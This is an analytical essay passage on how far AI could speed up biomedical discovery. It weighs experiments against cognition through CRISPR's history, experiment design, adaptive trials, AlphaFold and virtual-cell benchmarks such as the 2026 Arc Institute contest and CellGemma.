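Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come earlier is CRISPR. Bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in their own DNA. They use RNA copies of the spacers to recognise the same virus later and cut its DNA. Biologists turned this defence into a tool by supplying RNA that matches whatever gene they want to cut.

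| Date | What researchers did | What they needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A team in Osaka reported strange repeats in the DNA of *E. coli* | DNA sequencing |
| 1993 to 2000 | Francisco Mojica, in Spain, found similar repeats in many other microbes | DNA sequences from many species |
| 2003 to 2005 | Mojica and two other groups noticed that some spacers match viruses | Databases of viral and bacterial DNA |
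| 2007 | Scientists at Danisco, a food-ingredients company, showed that new spacers make bacteria resistant to viruses | Experiments on yoghurt bacteria |
| 2008 to 2011 | Several teams showed that RNA guides the system, that it cuts DNA, and that its cutting enzyme, Cas9, needs a second RNA | Experiments that built on one another |
| 2012 | Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues directed Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube | Knowledge of the second RNA |
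| 2013 | Two teams used Cas9 to edit human cells | A version of Cas9 adapted to human cells |
| 2023 | The FDA approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease | Patients, follow-up and a manufacturing process |

For roughly the first ten years of CRISPR research, biologists lacked data more than insight. Nobody can match a spacer to a virus that hasn't been sequenced. When Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with the public databases in 2003, only 88 matched a known sequence. In 1987 there were a handful of known spacers and very few viral genomes, so even a superhuman reader of the literature would probably have found no match.

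The next few years fit Amodei's account much better. The databases had grown, and Mojica, who had little money for laboratory work, made the connection on a computer. Rejections from several journals delayed his paper by more than a year. An AI that routinely compared every odd sequence with every known virus might have made the match around 2000. But Mojica's cheap project depended on databases that other people had spent heavily to fill.

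After 2007, the delay was mostly experimental. In 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer suggested using CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, and they applied for a patent. The idea therefore came sooner than Amodei suggests when he writes that it took 25 years for people to realise that they could repurpose CRISPR for gene editing. Marraffini and Sontheimer could not yet make it work as a tool, partly because nobody knew that Cas9 needed a second RNA. Charpentier's team found that RNA by sequencing a bacterium's RNA, and reported it in 2011.

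As a rough guess, much greater intelligence could have saved three to five years before 2005 and another two or three between 2007 and 2012. If enough data existed by about 2000, the remaining wait would have fallen from 12 years to between four and seven. The speed-up for this one discovery would be about two- or threefold, and smaller if we count from 1987. A tenfold rise in the rate of discoveries would therefore have to come mainly from pursuing many of them at once, which depends heavily on Amodei's premise that most are independent.

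Kjell Kleppe and colleagues described the principle of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, in 1971, but Kary Mullis conceived the method independently only in 1983. Some of that 12-year delay was unavoidable, because in 1971 chemists still found it very laborious to make the short pieces of DNA that PCR needs. By the late 1970s, though, a scientist who remembered Kleppe's idea could probably have developed it.

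### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers can also get more out of methods that already exist. An experiment is most informative when its result is hard to predict. If it has two possible results, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and always reads correctly, the expected information in bits is

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

An experiment with evenly balanced odds yields one bit, while one whose result is already 95 percent certain yields only 0.29.

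Suppose exactly one of 64 genes causes an effect, and researchers can switch off any group of genes together. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 32 experiments on average, while switching off half the remaining candidates each time takes six. No scientist can reliably do better with yes-or-no experiments, because identifying one gene out of 64 takes six bits of information and each experiment gives at most one.

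In 2004 Ross King and colleagues measured how much money could be saved by choosing experiments well. Their robot grew mutant yeasts on different nutrients to work out what certain genes do, and used the results to choose its next experiment. Choosing experiments at random cost about 100 times as much as the robot's method for the same accuracy, and always choosing the cheapest one cost about three times as much. However, the robot did only about as well as people on the same problem, so it saved almost nothing over a competent scientist, at least on a problem small enough for people to reason through.

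More recent results suggest that AI can do better than people when there are too many possibilities to reason through. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports on proteins designed to attach to a target called RBX1. In laboratory tests, 40 percent of the designs by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attached to the target, compared with 3.7 percent of those from human entrants in an earlier competition. At those rates, a laboratory has to test an average of 2.5 designs for each success instead of 27. Competition entrants may not be as good as the best specialists, and the gain varies with the target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates from 0 to 90 percent across 15 targets.

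In the laboratory with 100 slots, choosing experiments perfectly raised the number of useful ones from 20 to 100. Better choices can't raise it further, because every slot already holds a useful experiment. To learn more, researchers have to get several answers from one slot.

### Testing many things at once

Pooling reduces the number of separate experiments needed. In 2014 Ophir Shalem and colleagues wanted to know which genes, when disabled, let melanoma cells survive a cancer drug. They gave different cells in one large population different CRISPR guides, about 65,000 in all, which together could disable 18,080 genes. After two weeks of treatment, they sequenced the guides in the surviving cells. The guides that had become more common pointed to the genes whose loss helped cells survive, so one experiment replaced about 18,000 separate ones.

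The saving in cells was much smaller than the saving in experiments, because researchers need hundreds of cells per guide to distinguish a real effect from chance. At 400 cells per guide, Shalem's experiment would take 26 million cells. Better statistics can reduce the cost of such experiments further. In 2023 Douglas Yao and colleagues put several changes into each cell, or measured several cells together, and then calculated the effect of each change. They matched the accuracy of the usual method at about a tenth of the cost.

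Pooling works when each cell carries a label and shows the effect of its own change. Researchers can also pool changes inside an animal, by altering different cells of the same tumour or liver in different ways. But a mouse has only one blood pressure and one lifespan, so researchers can't use pooling to learn which of a thousand changes, each in a few of its cells, would make it live longer. Pooling also doesn't shorten the two weeks of drug treatment.

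A trial can use each patient to test more than one drug, which is a limited form of pooling. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. A quarter of them received both drugs, a quarter received neither, and the rest received one or the other. Each drug reduced deaths by about a quarter. Two separate trials of that size would have needed about 34,000 patients. Researchers could in principle test five drugs this way with the patients they now need for one, but the drugs may interfere with one another, and few doctors would give a patient five unproven drugs together.

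### Trials that change as results arrive

An adaptive trial follows preset rules for changing its design as results come in. Researchers can drop a drug that isn't working, add a new one, or stop early when the answer is clear. They can also compare several drugs with one shared control group. Testing five drugs in separate trials takes ten groups, while a shared trial takes six, which means 40 percent fewer patients if all the groups are the same size. With more drugs, the reduction approaches half, as long as the groups stay equal in size.

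The British RECOVERY trial reduced the number of patients it needed by comparing several COVID-19 treatments with a shared control group. By the end of June 2020, it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives and that hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir-ritonavir did not. Separate trials with the same numbers of patients in each comparison would have needed about 16,200 people. RECOVERY had recruited about 12,000, including some who were assigned to other treatments.

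Allowing a trial to stop early also reduces the number of patients it needs. If researchers check the results five times during the trial and the drug works as well as they expected, they will need about a fifth to a third fewer patients on average. AI could help by simulating thousands of possible designs before a trial starts, but the best design still has to meet the same statistical standards.

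All of this depends on results arriving while the trial is still recruiting. RECOVERY had its dexamethasone result about three months after its first patient joined, because its main outcome was death within 28 days. If a trial recruits everyone in one year and measures fractures after three, nobody will be left to reassign when the first results arrive. A surrogate endpoint that can be measured sooner would help, where a reliable one exists.

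Safety requirements also limit how far better trial design can reduce the number of patients. A shared control group means fewer people on placebo, but regulators still expect about 1,500 people to have taken a drug intended for long-term use. If a Phase III trial enrols 3,000 people and half of them take the drug, better design could roughly halve enrolment before reaching that limit. Together with the three- to fivefold gain from better selection of drugs, this would allow up to six to ten times as many approvals from the same number of patients, though few trials could achieve the full gain.

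### A one-day search through existing DNA data

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery made by searching data that others had already collected. Scientists had asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents this approach as a way to systematise discoveries like CRISPR, which also began when someone noticed something odd in nature.

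*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how about 950 agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input. They searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

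Human scientists then found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. In mid-October, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported that nobody knew what the system does and that there was no evidence it can edit genes.

Claude may not have been the first to find it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that his unpublished doctoral work at the University of Copenhagen describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He finds it more plausible that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company suggested.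 Anthropic denies learning from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre publishes his.

If Mestre is right, people could find this pattern without AI agents, just as three groups independently found the viral spacers of CRISPR. He had the expertise, since *UG/Abi*, which he wrote with Gao and colleagues, had already surveyed a family of bacterial reverse transcriptases. Human-led teams have made similar finds with computers. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Doudna's laboratory used predicted protein structures to find unknown Cas13 enzymes, a family of CRISPR proteins that target RNA instead of DNA. These examples support Amodei's belief that many discoveries can still be made from existing data. They also suggest that Claude's main contribution was speed, since it found in a day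 something that specialists were already finding more slowly.

The announcement angered some biologists. In a post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, one wrote that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Working out what CRISPR does took 20 years from the first report of the repeats. It should take far less time for the new system, because biologists now know which experiments to try. For instance, they can delete the repeats and see whether the virus still infects bacteria, but they have to grow the bacteria and viruses to do so.

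A quick search can easily produce more leads than a laboratory can test. If each of the 19 reports needed three months of experiments, and the laboratory could run four projects at a time, testing the leads from one day's search would take 15 months. Another day of searching would help only if it found leads worth testing before the ones already waiting.

Other kinds of data will be harder to search than DNA sequences, which have a common format and fill large public databases. Transformer describes biomedical records kept on old floppy disks and in handwritten notebooks, often without the details that would make them useful. AI may be able to read the handwriting, but it can't recover measurements that nobody recorded.

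### Whether innovation will go to the bottleneck

If laboratories become the bottleneck, people have more reason to improve them. Coey made this objection to Jones and Tonetti's growth model in March 2026. In their model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a preset pattern, and nobody can aim research at the task that is holding up the rest. Coey expects people to have intense economic incentives to aim research at that task.

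The incentive to make experiments cheaper should grow as the cost of thinking falls. If a programme spends half its budget on experiments, a method that makes them 10 percent cheaper saves 5 percent of the total. Once thinking costs almost nothing and nearly all the money goes on experiments, the same method saves almost 10 percent.

The record of such incentives is mixed. Customers would have been glad to pay less for genome sequencing, DNA synthesis and clinical trials. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 140,000-fold, from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold over roughly 25 years, from $20 to $0.10 per letter, but it has not fallen since 2020. The cost per patient of clinical trials has risen.

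One likely reason for the difference is the speed of feedback. Engineers can check a new sequencing machine within days by reading DNA whose sequence they already know, whereas checking a new way of running trials requires hospitals, patients, regulators and often years. Innovators may therefore concentrate on problems where they can learn quickly, even if the bottleneck is elsewhere. Anthropic's article on protein design acknowledges that most recent AI-enabled discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Some money does go to the bottleneck, though. The investor Jory Bell told Transformer that when he invests in AI-driven biology, he now favours companies that have found ways to produce data nobody else has.

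Sceptics answer that researchers have to build and validate any new method at the old speed. McCarty calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since AI could speed up biology but first needs faster experiments and better data. He also quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. An AI might have suggested the gasket as the cause sooner, but only if a person or robot had noticed the oily residue in the dish. Jacob Kimmel told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, which requires many small decisions based on faint signals.

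The sceptics are right about the first new method, but each method can shorten the work on the next. Suppose every round includes one year of biological processes that cannot be sped up, the other work on the first method takes two years, and each method halves that other work for its successor. New methods then arrive after 3, 5, 6.5 and 7.75 years, and six are finished within a decade, compared with three if every round took three years. If the biological processes take five years per round instead, only one method arrives within the decade. Directed innovation should therefore work much better for methods that researchers can validate in cells than for those that require long trials in people.

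Gene editing shows both how much time a new method can save and how long the method can take to develop. The first CRISPR therapy reached the market 11 years after the test-tube experiments of 2012. By early 2025, according to OpenAI, a team from several institutions could develop a personalised therapy for a single infant in six months. This comparison overstates the gain in speed, because the team did not have to run a large trial and was treating an inherited disease with a known genetic cause. The team could work so quickly because other scientists had already spent years developing the editing enzymes and the particles that carry them into the liver. Alzheimer's disease and most cancers have no comparable method yet, so even a very capable AI would have to spend the first part of its decade creating one.

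## Replacing experiments with theory and simulation

New methods can get more out of each experiment, but someone still has to run it. Some optimists hope that a mind far more intelligent than ours could skip many experiments by inferring the results from existing data. Cognition would then be a good substitute for experiments, and if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, rose to 1, there would no longer be a ceiling on how much progress added intelligence could produce.

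### What a superintelligence might learn from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave this idea its classic form in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that also makes an argument. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140. One night, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, transmitting a message. It ends after seven weeks and contains about half a megabyte of data. Over several years, scientists develop a theory that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders live far more slowly and never realise how much they have revealed. Yudkowsky wants readers to imagine a superintelligence in the scientists' position and humanity in the senders'.

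Yudkowsky's argument starts from a theoretical limit on learning from data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. The basic laws of physics fit on a few pages, so a perfect reasoner might need only thousands of bits to find them, and one photograph contains millions. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of this limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

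A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames would fit too many theories. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly approach each other. If two 100-gram apples floated half a metre apart in isolation, gravity would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and the slightest breeze would hide that. To measure this attraction, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls and a delicate balance shielded from the wind. The video would fit Newton's law, but it would look the same if it were filmed on an accelerating spaceship. Watching for longer would add little, because each new frame would mostly repeat the earlier ones.

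Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal denies that the frames could give it much support, so they could both be right. A good list of hypotheses is valuable in medicine, but a doctor needs to know which one is true. In Yudkowsky's own story, for example, the best minds on the planet studied the first picture for years and were left with two theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which arrived in about two minutes, ruled one out.

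Biology also differs from fundamental physics in that its facts don't follow from a few short equations. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, most of them the result of evolutionary accidents. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in a cell, but they can't use them to calculate what the cell will do. A human cell has roughly 10^14 atoms, and a standard simulation moves forward in steps of about 2 × 10^-15 seconds. At 100 operations per atom per step, a computer that does 10^18 operations per second would take more than ten billion years to simulate one cell for one day. A superintelligence would look for shortcuts, but it would have to learn or check them using data about real cells.

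### When existing data can't settle the question

Suppose researchers test 100 people for a disease and measure the level of a protein in their blood. Forty people have the disease and a high level of the protein, 40 have neither, 10 have only the disease and 10 have only the high level. At least three explanations fit these numbers perfectly.

| Explanation | How it produces the numbers | People ill if a drug had kept the protein low in everyone |
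|---|---|---|
| The protein causes the disease | 80% of people with a high level become ill, and 20% of the others | 20 |
| The disease raises the protein | 80% of ill people develop a high level, and 20% of the others | 50 |
| Something else causes both | Half of people have a gene variant, and the protein and the disease each follow it 89% of the time | 50 |

Testing a million people instead of 100 would give the same proportions and leave the same three explanations. No amount of intelligence would be enough to choose between them from these two measurements alone, because all three predict the same data. Their predictions differ only when the protein changes, so researchers have to change it or find a case where it has changed naturally.

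A more intelligent researcher would be better at finding such cases. For instance, inherited differences in the protein could support or weaken the first explanation. The researcher might also notice from old blood samples that the protein rises years before the disease, which counts against the second. Existing data can therefore settle some causal questions that people now consider open, if somebody happened to record the right comparison.

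Genetic data have a similar ambiguity. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a harmless variant can appear to cause a disease because it usually comes with a harmful one. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues addressed this with a model that predicts from the DNA sequence how a variant will affect gene activity. It found about twice as many of the variants that change gene activity in particular cell types as earlier models did, with nine out of ten of its identifications correct. The model substitutes computation for experiment, but it depended on a large stock of earlier experiments, because it learned from measurements across the whole genome in many types of cell.

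Chaotic systems such as the weather limit inference in a different way. If errors in measurement double at regular intervals,

Length of a useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error is 100 times as large as at the start, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add only 6.6 days, and a forecast for three months ahead would require instruments about 350 billion times as accurate.

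The objection that chaos and chance limit prediction is weaker for medicine than for weather. The body corrects many disturbances, such as changes in temperature or blood sugar, so errors in predicting them tend to shrink. Replacing a trial also requires predicting only a drug's average effect, which can be predictable even when no individual patient's course is. Chaos and chance matter more for questions such as when a particular tumour will become resistant to treatment, since that can depend on a mutation in a single cell. Doctors can correct the forecast as the disease progresses, but they need new measurements from the patient to do so.

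Some quantities were never measured. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that stops responding to a drug. A biopsy shows a few of its cells at one moment, and researchers can't follow those cells afterwards because measuring their contents kills them. Researchers can reconstruct part of the tumour's history, since mutations that all the cells share probably arose before mutations that only some of them have. But they can't work out how much of the drug reached the tumour if nobody measured it and nothing on record depends on it. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, saying that nobody can learn about a quantity from data that don't correlate with it.

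### Is human intelligence already near the limit?

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, and argues that this efficiency has an upper bound. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which yields little once the ball is nearly round. If people are already close to the bound, a superintelligence would need almost as many experiments as they do.

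People have already reached the bound on some problems, such as finding one gene among 64 in six experiments. But Yudkowsky answers that a bound can still be enormously far away, since even the power of a supernova is bounded. How far people are from the bound has to be determined separately for each problem. Chollet's claim is about learning from a given amount of experience, so it doesn't limit how many copies of an AI can work at once or how quickly they can read.

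People turned out to be very far from the limit of what could be inferred about protein structure from existing data. Thousands of biologists had access to the public data used by the AI system AlphaFold, but none of them could use those data to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately.

### Why AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it can attach to. Measuring the shape is slow. According to Transformer, a doctoral student can take years to isolate a handful of proteins for long enough to photograph them.

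The company DeepMind had three advantages when it developed AlphaFold to predict these shapes. First, biologists had been depositing their results since 1971 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that by 2020 held about 170,000 structures in a standard format. Second, the task was clearly defined, because the answer was a position in space for each atom. Third, predictions could be checked independently through CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, roughly the score that the organisers considered as good as an experiment.

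Computation replaced long experiments for many proteins in July 2021, when DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every human protein. DeepMind said it was confident about the positions of 58 percent of the amino acids, while experiments had covered 17 percent. A structural biologist quoted by Transformer looked at the database and felt that all their current work was done.

AlphaFold still depended on experiments, because it learned from protein structures that people had already measured, along with the sequences of related proteins from many species. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, the archive of measured structures would cost about $17 billion to recreate. The investment was worthwhile, since DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure in the archive. In the production function, experiments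 can therefore be a one-time cost when their results apply to many later questions.

AlphaFold's predictions also didn't replace other experiments. They mostly show a single static shape, but many proteins move as they work. They don't show what a protein does in the body or whether blocking it would help a patient. According to Transformer, molecular problems are the easiest for AI and the furthest removed from disease. Cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases, has no archive equivalent to the one AlphaFold learned from. An effective treatment might be a pill, a cell therapy or something nobody has tried, and checking whether it works can take years of follow-up. Most questions about common diseases lack at least one of AlphaFold's advantages, and many lack all of them.

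### Predicting how a cell responds to change

Researchers would like a similar success at the level of the whole cell, with a "virtual cell" model that predicts how a living cell responds to a drug or a change in a gene's activity. In the usual experiment, they reduce or increase the activity of one gene in many cells and then measure the activity of thousands of others. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, even without counting different drugs, doses and cell types. Researchers can't test every combination, so a reliable model would be very useful.

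Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. One test used data on the effects of perturbing 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The researchers gave the models the results for all the individual genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other half. All the models did substantially worse than adding together the separate effects of the two genes. They were also no better than a baseline that assumed no change at finding pairs whose joint effect was surprising, which are the pairs researchers most need a model to find.

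The second test was to predict the effects of altering single genes that the models had not seen altered. None of them consistently beat a forecast that gave the average result for every gene. A simple linear model trained on experiments that altered genes in a different type of cell consistently did best, while training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. The protein example suggests that this is because undisturbed cells show which genes are active together, but much less about which ones drive the others.

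Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer beat the leading deep-learning models with a simple method (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). In *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, plain averages did about as well as three established models.

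The models' developers had reported much better results, partly because of how they measured accuracy. In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) evaluated GEARS, a widely used model, on 509 genes whose alteration was not in its training data. Its predictions of overall gene activity had a correlation of 0.977 with the measurements. But altering one gene leaves most others unchanged, so a model can score very well by predicting the gene activity of an unaltered cell. When Gao compared only the predicted and actual changes, the correlation was 0.076, lower than the 0.267 obtained by predicting the average change every time.

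Gao also estimated how much better a model could do with the same experiments. He predicted each new gene's effect from the known genes with the most similar effects, which he identified using the new gene's measured effect. This raised the correlation to 0.592. A real forecast couldn't use that measurement, but the result suggests that the existing data hold much more information than GEARS extracts. A better reasoner might find some of it without new experiments.

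Opinions are more divided about newer models and more favorable measures. *VCBench* (2026) notes that measures focused on the specific effect of each change can reveal advantages of deep learning, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, considers the question open. The choice of measure should depend on how a laboratory plans to use the predictions. A laboratory that wants a shortlist of genes to test can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable if the predictions were replacing the test.

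### Two contests and a new model

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest to measure progress. In 2025 it altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and released some of the results for training. More than 300 teams submitted final predictions for the rest. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not consistently beat naive forecasts on all measures, though they had improved at recognising which genes would respond. The winning team combined deep learning with classical statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry that was based on a statistical model from 1970, led the contest for a while and finished 15th.

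The 2026 contest was closer to what researchers need. Some cells, such as rare types or diseased cells that don't survive in a dish, are very hard to experiment on. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) therefore asked teams to predict the effects of reducing a gene's activity in cell lines where they had seen no such experiment. The teams received measurements of the undisturbed cells and could use any other data.

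DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reported the results in November. The leading teams whose methods are known all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted those results for the new ones. They could do this because nearly all of the 300 genes had already been altered in other cell lines. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers and has a very large experimental dataset of its own, won with a score of 0.44. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, after combining 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The next five teams scored within 0.02 of them.

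The models captured what cell types have in common but missed much of what makes each one different. When researchers reduced the activity of the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical experiment changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

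A week later, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, reported a clear improvement in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They trained a language model on 564 million cells and then on the results of 15,905 interventions, involving drugs as well as genes. The model had to predict how each response would differ from the average one, so it couldn't score well by repeating the average. Because repeated experiments disagree, even a perfect model couldn't match an experiment exactly, so they measured how much of the achievable signal each model recovered. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49 percent, compared with 33 percent from predicting the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

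Wang and colleagues then used CellGemma to plan new experiments. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of the protein GPNMB, so that CAR-T cells could recognise and kill them. The model screened every gene and 15,000 compounds by computer. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds it favoured increased GPNMB and helped the CAR-T cells kill cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

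CellGemma can therefore replace a large part of a first screen, so a laboratory that would have tested thousands of compounds can start with a short list. It can't replace the test that follows, because it still misses about half of the achievable signal. That test also measures only gene activity in cells, which is often a poor guide to what happens in patients. A perfect virtual cell would save a great deal of laboratory work but leave clinical trials almost unchanged, except where it helped researchers choose better drugs.

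### Learning without a full theory

Optimists can answer that biologists don't need to understand cells to predict how they behave. Markov Bio, in an essay on biomedical progress, argues that researchers have wasted effort by insisting on mechanisms that people can follow. It suggests that machine learning could instead learn which interventions produce which results, and that its predictions would improve steadily as the data grew. AlphaFold supports this view, since it predicts how proteins fold without providing a simple theory of folding. So does aspirin, which doctors used for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

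This is a good answer to people who say that biology is too complicated to simulate. But it relies on far more data, and the main bottleneck, according to the essay, is "biocompute", the capacity to run experiments on living systems. The essay's case is therefore closer to an argument for more experiments than for doing without them.

According to the essay, the number of cells per study in one large collection has grown tenfold about every three years. If a model's error fell by a third with each tenfold increase in data, halving the error would take about 50 times as much data, or five years at that rate, which would be fast progress. However, most of the cells in that collection were unaltered, and the tests suggest that experimentally altered cells are much more informative. Illumina's victory is some evidence that collecting more altered cells helps, although the runners-up did well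 with public data.

How widely the data generalize matters more than how quickly they accumulate. The Protein Data Bank was worth its cost because all proteins follow the same chemistry. If cell types also share most of their rules, laboratories could measure a few hundred cell types and calculate the rest, but if each tissue and disease has too many rules of its own, every new question will need new experiments. The low similarity between real responses in the 2026 contest favours the second possibility, but only for a few cell lines and with today's models.

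### What would show that σ is above 1

If σ is above 1, a laboratory will spend a larger share of its budget on cognition when cognition gets cheaper, because it will use so much more cognition in place of experiments. If a laboratory spent half its budget on each and the price of cognition fell tenfold while the price of experiments stayed the same, cognition's share would rise to 91 percent with σ at 2 but fall to 24 percent with σ at 0.5. Economists could look for this shift in laboratories' accounts over the next few years, though rules about how to spend grants might hide it.

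A contest could test whether computation can replace an experiment by fixing the experimental data and letting teams vary only the intelligence of their models. The Arc Institute's contest lets teams bring their own data, so nobody can tell how much of Illumina's lead came from better models. If scores on fixed data kept rising until predictions for new cell types were as accurate as a repeated experiment, computation would have replaced that experiment. If scores levelled off well short of that and rose again only when laboratories supplied new data, intelligence and experimental data would still be complementary.

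Even a complete success would apply only to experiments of that kind. For medicine as a whole, the most convincing evidence would be accurate predictions of clinical trial results, published before the trials began. About a third of drugs get through Phase II, so a model that always predicted failure would be right about 67% of the time. If an AI were right 90% of the time, including for drugs with new targets, its accuracy would be very unlikely to be luck. Developers could then reasonably skip some Phase II trials, and prediction alone would begin to reduce the number of patients needed per approved drug.
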